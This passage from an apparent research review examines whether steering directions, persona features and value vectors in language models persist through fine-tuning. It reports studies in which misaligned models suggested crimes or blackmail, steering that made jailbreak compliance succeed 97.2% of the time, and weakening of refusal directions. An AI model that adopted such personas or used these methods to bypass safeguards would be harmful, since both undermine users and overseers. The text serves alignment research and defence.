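where $\mathbf{u}$ is perpendicular to the final direction. Steering with each part separately would show which one does the work. If it is the shared part, a core of the original feature has persisted and the defender has a good answer. If $\mathbf{u}$ works just as well, the two directions have little in common except their effect.

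Steering a model along quite different directions can have similar effects. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a mathematical reason. A small steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ changes the model's scores for possible next words by approximately $J\mathbf{v}$, where $J$ is a matrix of sensitivities. If there is a vector $\mathbf{v}_0$ for which $J\mathbf{v}_0=0$, then $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{v}_0$ steer the model identically, and no steering experiment at that layer can single out one direction as the real one.

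Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. They used two methods to extract directions for five traits in two models, and the cosine between the two directions for the same trait ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Steering with either direction gave similar trait scores, differing by less than 0.27 standard deviations. But the scores would also be similar if neither direction had much effect, and this seems the more likely explanation for the pair with a cosine of −0.54.

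Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted OLMo-3's evil direction in two other ways, from dialogues and from short stories. In the fully pretrained model, the three directions had cosines below 0.5 with one another, and each raised the evil score significantly on average. The extraction method can therefore change the direction almost as much as most of pretraining does.

These directions also produced different kinds of evil. The one from character descriptions led to more lashing out at challengers, while the one from dialogues led to more harm in the name of an ideal and hardly any cruelty for its own sake. An average evil score doesn't capture this difference. Whether two directions play the same role depends on how finely the role is described, just as whether they are the same feature depends on the cutoff for cosine similarity.

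### Reading a feature and steering with it

In the models that Tsatsos studied, the old probes for unsafe requests kept working although the direction had turned by up to 35° (a cosine of 0.82). They also worked on 2,474 prompts from other sources, including many harmless requests that sound dangerous, with AUC changes of −0.015 to +0.053.

The rotation was not specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and in the models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning, most of these directions rotated by similar amounts. A 30° rotation is apparently a general effect of such training, so we can infer little from it about any one trait.

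An angle of 73° is a much harder test for a probe than for steering. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two equally round clouds, as Tsatsos assumes, and a model's own probe separates them with an AUC of 0.92. A probe at 73° to the right direction then keeps only 30% of the separation, and its AUC drops to about 0.66. OLMo-3's early directions could therefore be poor detectors of a trait and still be able to produce it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not test them as detectors, and Tsatsos did not measure behaviour. Probe transfer tests when a state arises, which is the upstream half of its causal role, and steering tests what the state does, which is the downstream half, but nobody has yet run both tests on the same trait.

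### A persona feature in GPT-4o

In the next case, the feature stays in place and becomes more active. Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other topics, with 6,000 examples per topic. After the car maintenance training, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice did not cause this effect.

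To find out what had changed inside, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining data, on the assumption that the important features form during pretraining. The search had four steps:

1. Run the original and the retrained model on 44 open-ended questions and record the average activation of each of the 2.1 million features.
2. Rank the features by how much their activation rose, and keep the top 1,000.
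3. Steer with each of these, and keep the ones that most increase malicious answers when added to the original model and reduce them when subtracted from the retrained ones.
4. Look at the texts that activate each remaining feature most strongly.

The strongest of the ten remaining features activated on toxic speech by morally dubious characters and on users' attempts to get past the model's safeguards by giving it another persona, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed their malicious answers. The rise in its activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

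Nine other features also mattered, many of them related to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did lead to errors. The malicious behaviour was therefore probably a mixture of several traits.

The autoencoder's list of directions is fixed, so this method can show that an old direction has become more or less active but not that it has rotated. A feature that had rotated by 30° would look somewhat weaker. The steering results are better evidence that the feature persisted, because the old direction still had the expected effect in the retrained models. Wang and colleagues expected their brief fine-tuning to leave most features unchanged and note that studying longer training might require other tools.

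*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how a change to the weights can turn up an existing feature. In the simplest update, a layer's weights $W$ change by $\mathbf{b}\mathbf{a}^{\top}$. For an input $\mathbf{x}$, the layer's output becomes

$$W\mathbf{x}+(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{b}.$$

If $\mathbf{b}$ points along an existing persona direction, training has added $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ to the strength of that persona without changing the direction. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ determines which inputs get this increase. Training on bad advice could favour such an update because strengthening the persona makes many kinds of bad answer more likely at once, which is more efficient than learning each one separately.

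### What later studies confirm and revise

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same general pattern in four openly available models. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice about the same topic, to exclude changes caused by the topic. Features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass safeguards had risen, and features for refusal and the assistant's identity had fallen. Steering with one feature made Gemma 3 27B give malicious answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Steering could also bring the rate in misaligned models back down to about 1%.

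The features whose activation changed most did not have the largest effect when steered, and the features that best produced malice were not always the best at removing it. A rise in activation can therefore identify candidate causes of a change in behaviour, but it is a poor measure of how much each feature contributes.

A feature can also matter when its activity falls. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the features that became less active in GPT-4o after training on bad advice. The one that dropped most is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies, and restoring it reduced malicious answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models. But suppressing such features in the original model often produced little malice. They seem to protect against malicious behaviour, whereas the toxic persona drives it.

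*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether harmful training relies on structure already in the model. Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B identical answers paired with descriptions of either a reckless or a careful speaker, and extracted the main directions in which its activations differed between the two. Removing these directions throughout training on bad data cut malicious answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the untouched model raised malicious answers to as much as 45.4%. But removing the persona directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of its malicious answers. They were apparently needed for the behaviour to form, but may account for only part of it afterwards. Removing them during training also stopped the model from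 learning the bad advice itself, so the intervention may have blocked all learning from the bad data.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to the idea that one evil persona is behind every case of emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models trained on different harmful data. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas ablating the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. However, each direction combines everything that differs between two sets of answers, so a shared persona feature could still be one component among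 others that depend on the data.

They also found that malice after training was strongest on prompts whose activations in the original model were close to the training data (the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73). Models that were only prompted to be evil showed no such pattern on average, but OLMo was an exception, with a correlation of about −0.66 for the prompted persona and −0.65 for the trained one. The finding about training is more solid, and it suggests that the extra push varies with the input, as the vector $\mathbf{a}$ allows.

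Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time originally, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. In Qwen3-235B, activations for different characters varied along fewer directions after the harmful training. Strengthening one persona equally for every character could not cause this reduction, because their measure ignores uniform shifts. However, the internal effect was small outside the last layers and was measured in only one training run per condition.

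### Whether a stronger trait is a different value

Changing a feature's strength can change a network's choice even when every feature's direction stays the same. With a readout of (1, −1), the two-option network favours benefit and avoids cost. It scores A = (3, 2) at 1 and B = (1, 1) at 0, so it picks A. If the strength of cost in the hidden layer triples, A scores −3 and B scores −2, so the network picks B. The cosine between the old and new cost directions is 1, and an old probe for cost would still rank the options correctly.

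The network still favours benefit and avoids cost, but it now accepts at most a third of a unit of extra cost for a unit of extra benefit, down from one unit. Many of the values people care about in an AI system are trade-off rates like this, such as how much helpfulness it gives up to avoid a given risk. A large enough change in the rate should therefore count as a change in the system's values, even though each component value persists.

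GPT-4o's case involves more than a change of rate. Its toxic persona feature formed in pretraining, where a model has to predict what villains say. A model can represent a villain without being villainous, as a novelist can. If having the feature were enough to have a malicious value, the original GPT-4o would already have had one, which is implausible because it did not act on one. The same argument applies to OLMo-3's evil direction, which the model first used to continue stories about Alex.

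The causal-role criterion fits this case better because it takes into account which situations produce the state. Before the harmful training, the feature responded mainly to other characters' speech and to prompts that asked for a persona. Afterwards, it was more active when GPT-4o answered ordinary questions as itself. When activated, it affected the output much as before, but it had started to arise in new situations. If its activation had only doubled on the same villainous texts, it would be more accurate to say that its old role had become stronger.

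### What a check for presence would miss

A monitor that measured how active each feature is on a fixed set of ordinary prompts, and compared the result with an earlier version of the model, would be better than one that checked only whether the features exist. The toxic persona feature exists in GPT-4o both before and after the harmful training, so checking for its existence would not detect a change. The same check would miss the fall in the assistant feature's activity unless that feature had disappeared entirely.

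Such a monitor might give early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active with as little as 5% bad data, although the model gave no misaligned answers in their tests at that level. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But an alarm at 5% could also be a false alarm, since the model's answers in the tests were not yet misaligned.

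The choice of prompts matters as well. If malice is strongest on prompts close to the training data, as Li and colleagues found, a fixed set of general questions could miss a change confined to one topic. A probe's threshold also may not carry over from one prompt set to another. When Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of unsafe prompts in one set, the probe caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another, even though the model had not changed.

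How often a developer needs to check a model's features depends partly on the training method. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), traits mostly persisted or faded under repeated supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data. Repeated direct preference optimisation could amplify them while the model stayed coherent, but restarting from the base model in each cycle prevented this. Measuring features between rounds is therefore most useful when each round of preference training continues from the last.

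## Benevolence and compassion: trained-in and prompted values

Researchers have begun to look inside models for benevolence and compassion, which are values in the ordinary sense, as well as for stand-ins such as refusing, swearing and talking like a villain. A model may act benevolently because training disposed it to, or because a prompt told it to. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared these two cases in seven openly available chat models. It used ten values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including power, security, tradition and benevolence, which Schwartz defines as concern for the welfare of people one is often in contact with.

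### Two vectors for one value

Han and colleagues collected 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered them with no system prompt, and again with a system prompt that assigned it a value, for example by telling it that it valued stimulation and defining the term. GPT-4o-mini then judged which answers expressed the value. On 300 sample items, its judgments matched those of human annotators 91.5% of the time.

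They built a value vector in the same way as a refusal direction, from answers that did and did not express the value. These vectors are unrelated to the value vectors of GPT-2's neurons. Each value has an intrinsic vector, built from answers given without a system prompt, and a prompted vector, built from answers given with one. For achievement, advice on getting a pay rise counted as expressing the value, and advice on not measuring one's worth by productivity did not. These two answers were to different questions, so a vector may partly track the topic of the conversation.

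The two vectors for the same value had a positive cosine at every layer but were not identical. To isolate what is unique to the intrinsic vector, Han and colleagues removed its component along the prompted vector, just as ablation removes a direction from an activation. Removing the prompted vector's component along the intrinsic one gives the part unique to the prompted vector.

They also looked for value neurons, the feed-forward neurons that help write these vectors. The two vectors for a value span a plane, and the value neurons are those whose output has the largest component in that plane (for example, the top 15%). A neuron counts as shared if this component lies within 30° of the direction the two vectors have in common, and as unique to one mechanism if the component lies within 30° of the perpendicular direction, on that mechanism's side.

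### What the mechanisms share

Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with each vector and gave it Schwartz's questionnaire, in which respondents rate on a six-point scale how similar they are to a described person. They also let the model answer freely and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 10. The table shows the average rise in score across the ten values and five languages, although all the vectors came from English text.

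| Vector added | Questionnaire | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the prompted part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the intrinsic part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Removing the shared part cut the intrinsic vector's effect on the questionnaire by 73% and the prompted vector's by 27%. In free answers, both lost about half their effect. The results for neurons were similar. Amplifying the shared neurons sevenfold raised Qwen's questionnaire score by 1.44, compared with 0.86 for the neurons unique to the prompted mechanism and 0.39 for those unique to the intrinsic one. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, however, amplifying any of the three groups lowered the average score.

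The shared part also seems to represent what the values mean. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with similar values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The ten shared directions roughly reproduced this circle, but the directions that separate the two mechanisms did not.

The part unique to the intrinsic mechanism mostly makes the wording more varied. The part unique to the prompted mechanism has more to do with following instructions than with any particular value. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors was similar for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.476. When Han and colleagues added the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests with an encouraging system prompt succeeded 97.2% of the time on one benchmark, up from 13.3%.

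A state that makes a model go along with instructions might also make it agree with whatever a questionnaire describes. This would explain why the part unique to the prompted vector raised questionnaire scores far more than the part unique to the intrinsic vector, but had no real advantage in free answers. A simple test would be to check whether steering toward benevolence also raises the score for power.

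### When one mechanism survives and the other does not

Han and colleagues found that one value can have two partly different mechanisms in the same model at the same time, one trained in and one prompted. They did not retrain their models, but their results suggest that retraining could damage either mechanism.

If only the intrinsic mechanism survived, the model would still tend to act benevolently, but prompts would do less to strengthen or change that tendency. If only the prompted mechanism survived, the model could act benevolently when prompted, but it would no longer have the value, because a different prompt could make it act ruthlessly.

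This verdict applies only to the model itself. If a developer puts the same instruction to be benevolent before every conversation, the product as a whole has a lasting disposition, though part of it is in the prompt and not in the weights. That product would lose the value if it lost the prompted mechanism. A claim that a value has persisted should therefore specify whether it covers the model alone or the model with its usual prompt.

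Damage to the shared part would weaken both mechanisms. If retraining removes only the unprompted value, the more likely cause is that ordinary situations no longer activate the shared part, while a system prompt still does. Steering would then have the same effects as before. To detect the loss, a researcher would have to measure how active the shared part is on the same dilemmas, with and without the prompt, before and after retraining.

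Steering tests are also less informative for values that a model already expresses strongly. In one dilemma, a manager must decide whether to make an employee with troubles at home work overtime. The unsteered Qwen model already suggested flexible hours and a later deadline, so steering toward benevolence could add little. Across models and values, steering had a smaller effect where the original score was higher (correlation of −0.66 for intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones). Part of this is arithmetic, because the effect is the new score minus the original one. Still, a model that had become *less* benevolent could respond more to steering, so comparisons before and after retraining need similar starting scores.

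Han and colleagues suggest that the shared part forms mainly in pretraining and that the instruction-following part comes from later training in obeying requests. But when they steered a Qwen base model against the instruction-following direction, its compliance with harmful requests fell from 89.5% to 56.5%, so some of that mechanism exists before post-training.

### Compassion for animals after further training

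Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, followed one value, compassion for animals, through retraining. They first taught it to Llama-3.1-8B by mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining in which the model learns to predict further texts, in this case 3,000 synthetic documents containing compassionate reasoning about animals. They then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as answering questions and summarising, and another on 5,000 coding examples, with the same settings. They also tried reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts of each kind, with different helpfulness prompts from those used in fine-tuning.

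The main test, ANIMA, scores answers on 13 aspects of moral reasoning about animals. In one question, a farmer is thinking of culling the wild horses on a property. The helpfulness-trained model gave methods, permits and a price per head, and scored 0%. The coding-trained model also suggested culling, but discussed humane killing and fertility control, and scored 100%. A second test, MORU, covers wider moral questions, including how to treat a grandmother with dementia. Another language model scored all the answers.

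| | ANIMA, English | ANIMA, other languages | MORU, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| After mid-training | 60.2% | 38.6% | 58.0% |
| Then helpfulness examples | 35.7% | 22.9% | 46.4% |
| Then coding examples | 65.2% | 48.6% | 71.9% |
| Then helpfulness reinforcement learning | 15.4% | | |
| Then coding reinforcement learning | 30.3% | | |

Fine-tuning on helpfulness examples greatly reduced the compassion score, while fine-tuning on code left it about the same. Reinforcement learning on code, however, halved the score. The two reinforcement learning runs used different reward models, so the difference between their scores may not come from the subject of the training alone.

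All the fine-tuning data was in English, but the gap on ANIMA was nearly as large in other languages. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that English value vectors steer a model in other languages too. The MORU result is much less reliable. When Seawell and colleagues reran the same 67 English scenarios as part of a multilingual test, the gap between the two models shrank from 25.5 points to 2.8, a difference small enough to be chance.

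Seawell and colleagues' main explanation is that everyday helpfulness involves giving opinions and advice, which may draw on the same internal representations as moral concern, whereas code draws mostly on others. They also suggest that training a model to please its users makes it less likely to raise concerns that nobody asked about.

Some of the drop was probably general damage to the model. On ANIMA's control questions, the score fell from 56% to 22% after helpfulness training and rose to 78% after coding training, and two of 20 sampled answers from the helpfulness-trained model were partly incoherent. The study didn't test a third kind of training data, such as mathematics, so we can't tell whether helpfulness training is unusually harmful or coding training unusually harmless. It also has no score for Llama from before it saw the compassion documents, so we can't tell how much of the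 original 60.2% came from those documents.

### Preferences on topics that training did not cover

The helpfulness data was not about animals, which raises the question of how far training moves values on topics it does not mention. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. They trained three base models on reworded versions of some questions, varying the share of answers that came from each group from 0% to 100%. Of the model's answers that matched either group, they then measured the share that matched the first.

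On questions that the training covered, the models favored one group's answers more strongly than the data did. On the remaining questions, they shifted in the same direction but by less. Most of the shift occurred as the first group's share of the data rose from 30% to 70%, and more extreme mixtures added little. Preferences therefore spread to new questions, but these were still survey questions on which the same two groups disagreed. General helpfulness examples are much less closely related to animal welfare than the new questions were to the ones used in training.

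Another of Liu and colleagues' results is closer to the compassion case. They trained small models on the outputs of larger models with learned preferences. The small models acquired those preferences even though the tasks contained no opinion questions, so training data can evidently transmit a preference without mentioning its subject.

Liu and colleagues also found that the training method matters. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed any earlier preference. Direct preference optimisation on a balanced mixture changed the models only slightly, and reinforcement learning sometimes failed to remove a preference whatever the mixture. In Seawell and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reinforcement learning did the most damage.

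The format of the answers may explain the difference. Both teams used a method that compares several of the model's own answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. A model with a firm preference keeps choosing the same option on a survey question, which leaves little to compare. Open-ended answers nearly always differ, and the reward model can give higher scores to those that leave out animal welfare.

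Models that give similar answers can also differ in how easily those answers change, depending on their training history. Liu and colleagues compared models that had all ended with a Republican lean. A prompt designed to override the preference flipped 10% of answers in models that had been neutral after the first stage of training, but only 2% in models that had leaned Republican from that stage on. Activation steering flipped 16% and 6%, respectively. Some of this difference may arise because the second group leaned further Republican.

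### Lost, outweighed or no longer triggered

Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training displaces the model's representations of compassion, but also that it may have suppressed them without destroying them. They measured only the model's answers, so they cannot tell which happened.

Let $s$ be the strength of the compassion state on a question about animals, and $g$ the amount by which one unit of it raises the model's score for mentioning the animals' welfare over leaving it out. If $b$ is everything else that bears on the choice, the margin is

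$$m = g\,s + b.$$

With $g=2$, $s=1$ and $b=-1$, the margin is 1, and the model mentions the animals. Several different changes would each lower the margin to −1 and produce the same answer.

| What happened to the value | Change | What internal measurements would show |
|---|---|---|
| No longer triggered | $s=0$ | The state is weak on ordinary farming questions, but adding it still has its old effect |
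| No longer read | $g=0$ | The state is as strong as before, but adding it does nothing |
| Outweighed | $b=-3$ | The state's strength and effect are unchanged, but something else pushes harder the other way |
| Lost | No state fills the role | Even a search for new directions finds nothing that responds to harm to animals and moves the choice |

If compassion is only outweighed, both the feature and its causal role persist, although the model now trades compassion off differently against other things. If inputs no longer activate the feature, or later computations no longer use it, the feature persists but its causal role does not. If the feature itself is lost, neither persists.

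To tell these cases apart, a researcher could extract a compassion direction from the mid-trained Llama, then measure its strength and steering effect in the two fine-tuned copies. The researcher would also need to test the original Llama as a control, since any large language model probably represents animal suffering to some extent. A simpler test, which needs the same control, is to tell the helpfulness-trained model to value animal welfare and see whether its score recovers. If the original Llama scored just as well with that prompt, the recovery would show only that the prompted mechanism still worked.

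The fine-tuning lasted at most 250 steps. In Luo and colleagues' experiments on grammar, models stopped using expressions long before they stopped understanding them. If values behave the same way, such short training is more likely to have suppressed them than erased them.

### Fixed probes on trained-in dispositions

In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured the internals of models with trained-in dispositions, including concern for animals. They used about 40,000 synthetic documents describing an AI that cares strongly about animal welfare and withholds information from users who seem to be harming animals. They trained some finished assistants directly on these documents. For others, they used a method they call grafting, in which they trained the base model on the documents and then added the resulting change in weights to the finished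 assistant.

They fitted truth probes to the unmodified model's activations on 1,600 true and false statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts, then applied the probes to the retrained models without refitting them. The table gives the probes' AUC on the animal-welfare models, first for unrelated true and false statements and then for statements about whether people, places, companies and other things are real or fictional.

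| | True or false | Real or fictional |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unmodified | 1.000 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 0.993 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained directly | 0.984 | 0.618 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, unmodified | 1.000 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 1.000 | 0.840 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trained directly | 0.972 | 0.779 |

The probes still identified ordinary truths almost perfectly, so the training had not simply scrambled the activations they read. But in Qwen they had become much worse at telling real things from invented ones. The documents described a fictional company and its AI as real, and the models became more likely to treat other fictional things as real too. Averaged over the four dispositions that Nutter and colleagues trained, the directly trained Qwen models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%.

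Further fine-tuning on conversations in which the model conceals its disposition reversed this loss. It raised the Qwen figure to 0.91 for both the grafted and the directly trained animal-welfare models, above the original 0.844.

These probes measured beliefs rather than concern for animals, but they are a useful template for the compassion study. A researcher could fit a compassion probe to the mid-trained Llama, apply it unchanged to both fine-tuned copies, and use truth probes on unrelated statements as a control. If the compassion probe failed while the truth probes still worked, the damage would be fairly specific to compassion. A newly trained probe would then show whether the information was lost or only represented differently.

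Nutter and colleagues also repeated part of Seawell and colleagues' design and added the missing comparison. They mid-trained Qwen3-14B's base model on the animal-welfare documents mixed with ordinary text, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. A judge scored how strongly the model's answers expressed the disposition, from 0 to 100. The model scored 46, against 29 for a control model that had the same training without the documents, so some of the value survived. When they instead added the weight change from mid-training to the control model after its post-training, it scored 72.

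This comparison is evidence against the simplest version of "outweighed", in which post-training only adds a fixed push against the value. Both models had the same post-training data, so a fixed push should have held them back equally. It seems more likely that post-training weakened what mid-training had taught, or that it pushed harder against the value in the model that already had it.

The same pattern appeared in a model with 120 billion weights, which other researchers had mid-trained on documents about how an AI should behave. Before post-training, it used blackmail in 0% of runs of a test scenario, compared with 19% for a control. After supervised fine-tuning, the rates were 31.5% and 37%. When the researchers added the weight change from mid-training to the fine-tuned control, its rate fell to 1.2%. To find out whether post-training had stopped ordinary situations from triggering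 the relevant state, researchers could measure how strongly it arises on the same prompts in the mid-trained model and in the control with the added weight change.

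## Two ways to protect a value during later learning

Ordinary helpfulness training unintentionally weakened Llama's compassion for animals. An engineer who wants a value to survive such training has to decide what must stay constant. One approach holds the internal feature in place while the rest of the network learns, which makes sense under the representational criterion. Another lets the feature change and checks after every step that the network still makes the required judgments, which is closer to the causal-role criterion. As stand-ins, the tests again use refusal of harmful requests in language models and rules about helping people in a tiny artificial world.

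### Penalising movement along the refusal direction

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction at every layer while three chat models trained on logic problems and general dialogue. In all three, the direction moved steadily away from the original, most sharply during the first pass through the data. To limit this, they added a penalty, the projection constraint, to the ordinary training loss:

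$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\big|\,\mathbf{r}^{(l)}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{j}-\mathbf{r}^{(l)}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{j,0}\,\big|\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf{r}^{(l)}$ is the unit-length refusal direction at layer $l$, $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of a training answer, $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{j,0}$ is the original model's activation at the same token, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if every activation keeps its original component along the refusal direction, however far it moves in other directions.

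With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2, the models learned the new task as well as without the penalty. With $\alpha$ at 1 or 2, they gave fewer harmful answers but learned the task less well. Du and colleagues therefore also tried a strong penalty during the early passes and none afterwards. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, meaning that the model answered a harmful prompt without using a recognised refusal phrase. The figures are averages over six sets of prompts, four of which used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

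| Attack success | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty early | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty early, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning in every row with a penalty. The light penalty helped less when applied only at the last layer than at all layers (48.3% against 28.8% on Llama-2).

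The light penalty alone hardly helped Llama-3, but adding the safety examples cut attack success to 9.2%. Du and colleagues tested the examples without the penalty or any other safeguard only on Llama-2, where attack success fell to 35.3%, so at least in that model the penalty made a substantial contribution of its own. The examples may help partly because the penalty applies only to the training texts. If these are all harmless, nothing directly keeps the model's activations from changing on harmful requests.

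Less drift went with fewer harmful answers, but this doesn't prove that drift caused the harm. A penalty also restrains learning in general, and a control that held activations in place along a random direction would help separate that effect from the effect of reducing drift. Replay-trained Mistral is a counterexample to this pattern, since its direction drifted far while its harmful answers nearly disappeared.

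### Protecting several directions

Because more than one direction can control refusal, Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protected a small set of them. They froze the chat model's weights and trained small modules that edit its activations, changing $\mathbf{h}$ to $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$. If the columns of $B$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the refusal directions, the loss is

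$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert BB^{\top}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}-\mathbf{h})\big\rVert^2 .$$

Multiplying by $BB^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the edit that lies among the protected directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the only protected direction is (1, 0), an edit of (0.5, 3) gives a penalty of 0.25 before scaling by $\lambda$, and the 3 adds nothing to it. Asif and Amiri computed $B$ once from the original model and kept it fixed so that the protected directions would not shift as the model changed.

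After ordinary fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 69% to 75% of the harmful requests on three benchmarks, compared with 0.9% to 2.0% under RefusalGuard. With RefusalGuard, its accuracy on three general benchmarks was 6 to 9 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. After harmless training on mathematics, medicine or general instructions, the model failed to refuse 33% to 40% of harmful requests without RefusalGuard and 3.5% to 5.5% with it. RefusalGuard lowered accuracy on the newly learned task by about two points.

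Part of that advantage comes from freezing the weights, so a fairer test of the penalty compares the same modules with and without it. Attack success on Llama-3.1-8B was 41% with $\lambda = 0$, 12% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 7% with $\lambda = 0.5$, the level before training. General performance at these settings fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9%.

The safety figures are less reassuring than they look. In the test with ten harmful examples, 98% of the protected Llama's answers on one benchmark counted as refusals, yet 33% were rated at or near the maximum for harmfulness, so at least 31% counted as both refusals and highly harmful. Either many answers began with a refusal and then complied, as the fine-tuned Qwen coding model's answers did, or one of the measures is unreliable. Neither study reports how often its protected models refused harmless requests, although such refusals had risen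 sharply in replay-trained Mistral.

Both penalties can also miss a change in behavior. Suppose refusal lies along (1, 0), a harmful request produces the activation (2, 1), and a later layer computes the score for refusing as the first number minus the second. The score is 1, so the model refuses. If training moves the activation to (2, 5), both penalties are zero, but the score is now −3 and the model complies. The refusal feature is as strong as before, but the second number now outweighs it. With the projection constraint, the later layer can also change, because training still updates its weights.

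### The old direction at a new layer

Holding a feature in place assumes that the original feature is the one worth keeping. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* tests this after the damage has occurred. The experiment used a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on medical data. It took the refusal direction from the original or the fine-tuned model and strengthened it at the layer where a search had found it in one model or the other. Each edit changed a layer's weights $W$ to

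$$W' = W+\alpha\,\mathbf{r}\mathbf{r}^{\top}W,$$

which amplifies whatever the layer already writes along $\mathbf{r}$. The table gives the success rates of two attacks. GCG searches automatically for a string of text that makes the model comply, and the other attack manipulates how the model selects its words.

| Direction taken from | Layer edited | GCG | Manipulated word selection |
|---|---|---|---|
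| No edit | | 31% | 18.4% |
| Original model | Fine-tuned model's | 4% | 10.8% |
| Original model | Original model's | 20% | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model's | 25% | 16.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | Original model's | 27% | 18.6% |

The best combination was the old direction at the new layer. Protecting only the original layer would therefore have targeted the wrong place, and searching the fine-tuned model afresh would have given a worse direction. However, this result comes from one model, and with the usual chat formatting the best edit raised the success rate of the word-selection attack from 1.4% to 2.8%.

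The old direction outperformed the new one because it was more selective. At the last token of the prompt, where the model starts its answer, amplifying the old direction affected harmful prompts much more than harmless ones, while amplifying the new direction affected both to a more similar degree. This may be partly because the search had found the new direction four tokens earlier in the prompt. The old direction had not survived any better, since the layer's output along both directions had fallen by about a quarter. Almost none of that loss came from the layer's own weights, so the damage must have occurred earlier in the network.

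The full method edits only the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. It reduced attack success on harmful requests from each model's own field in all five models fine-tuned on medical, legal or financial data. The strongest reduction was in a financial Gemma-2 model, from 71.8% to 7.0%. Refusals of 1,000 ordinary instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. This may understate any overcaution, because ordinary instructions are an easier test than harmless requests that sound dangerous.

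### When a fixed probe supplies the training signal

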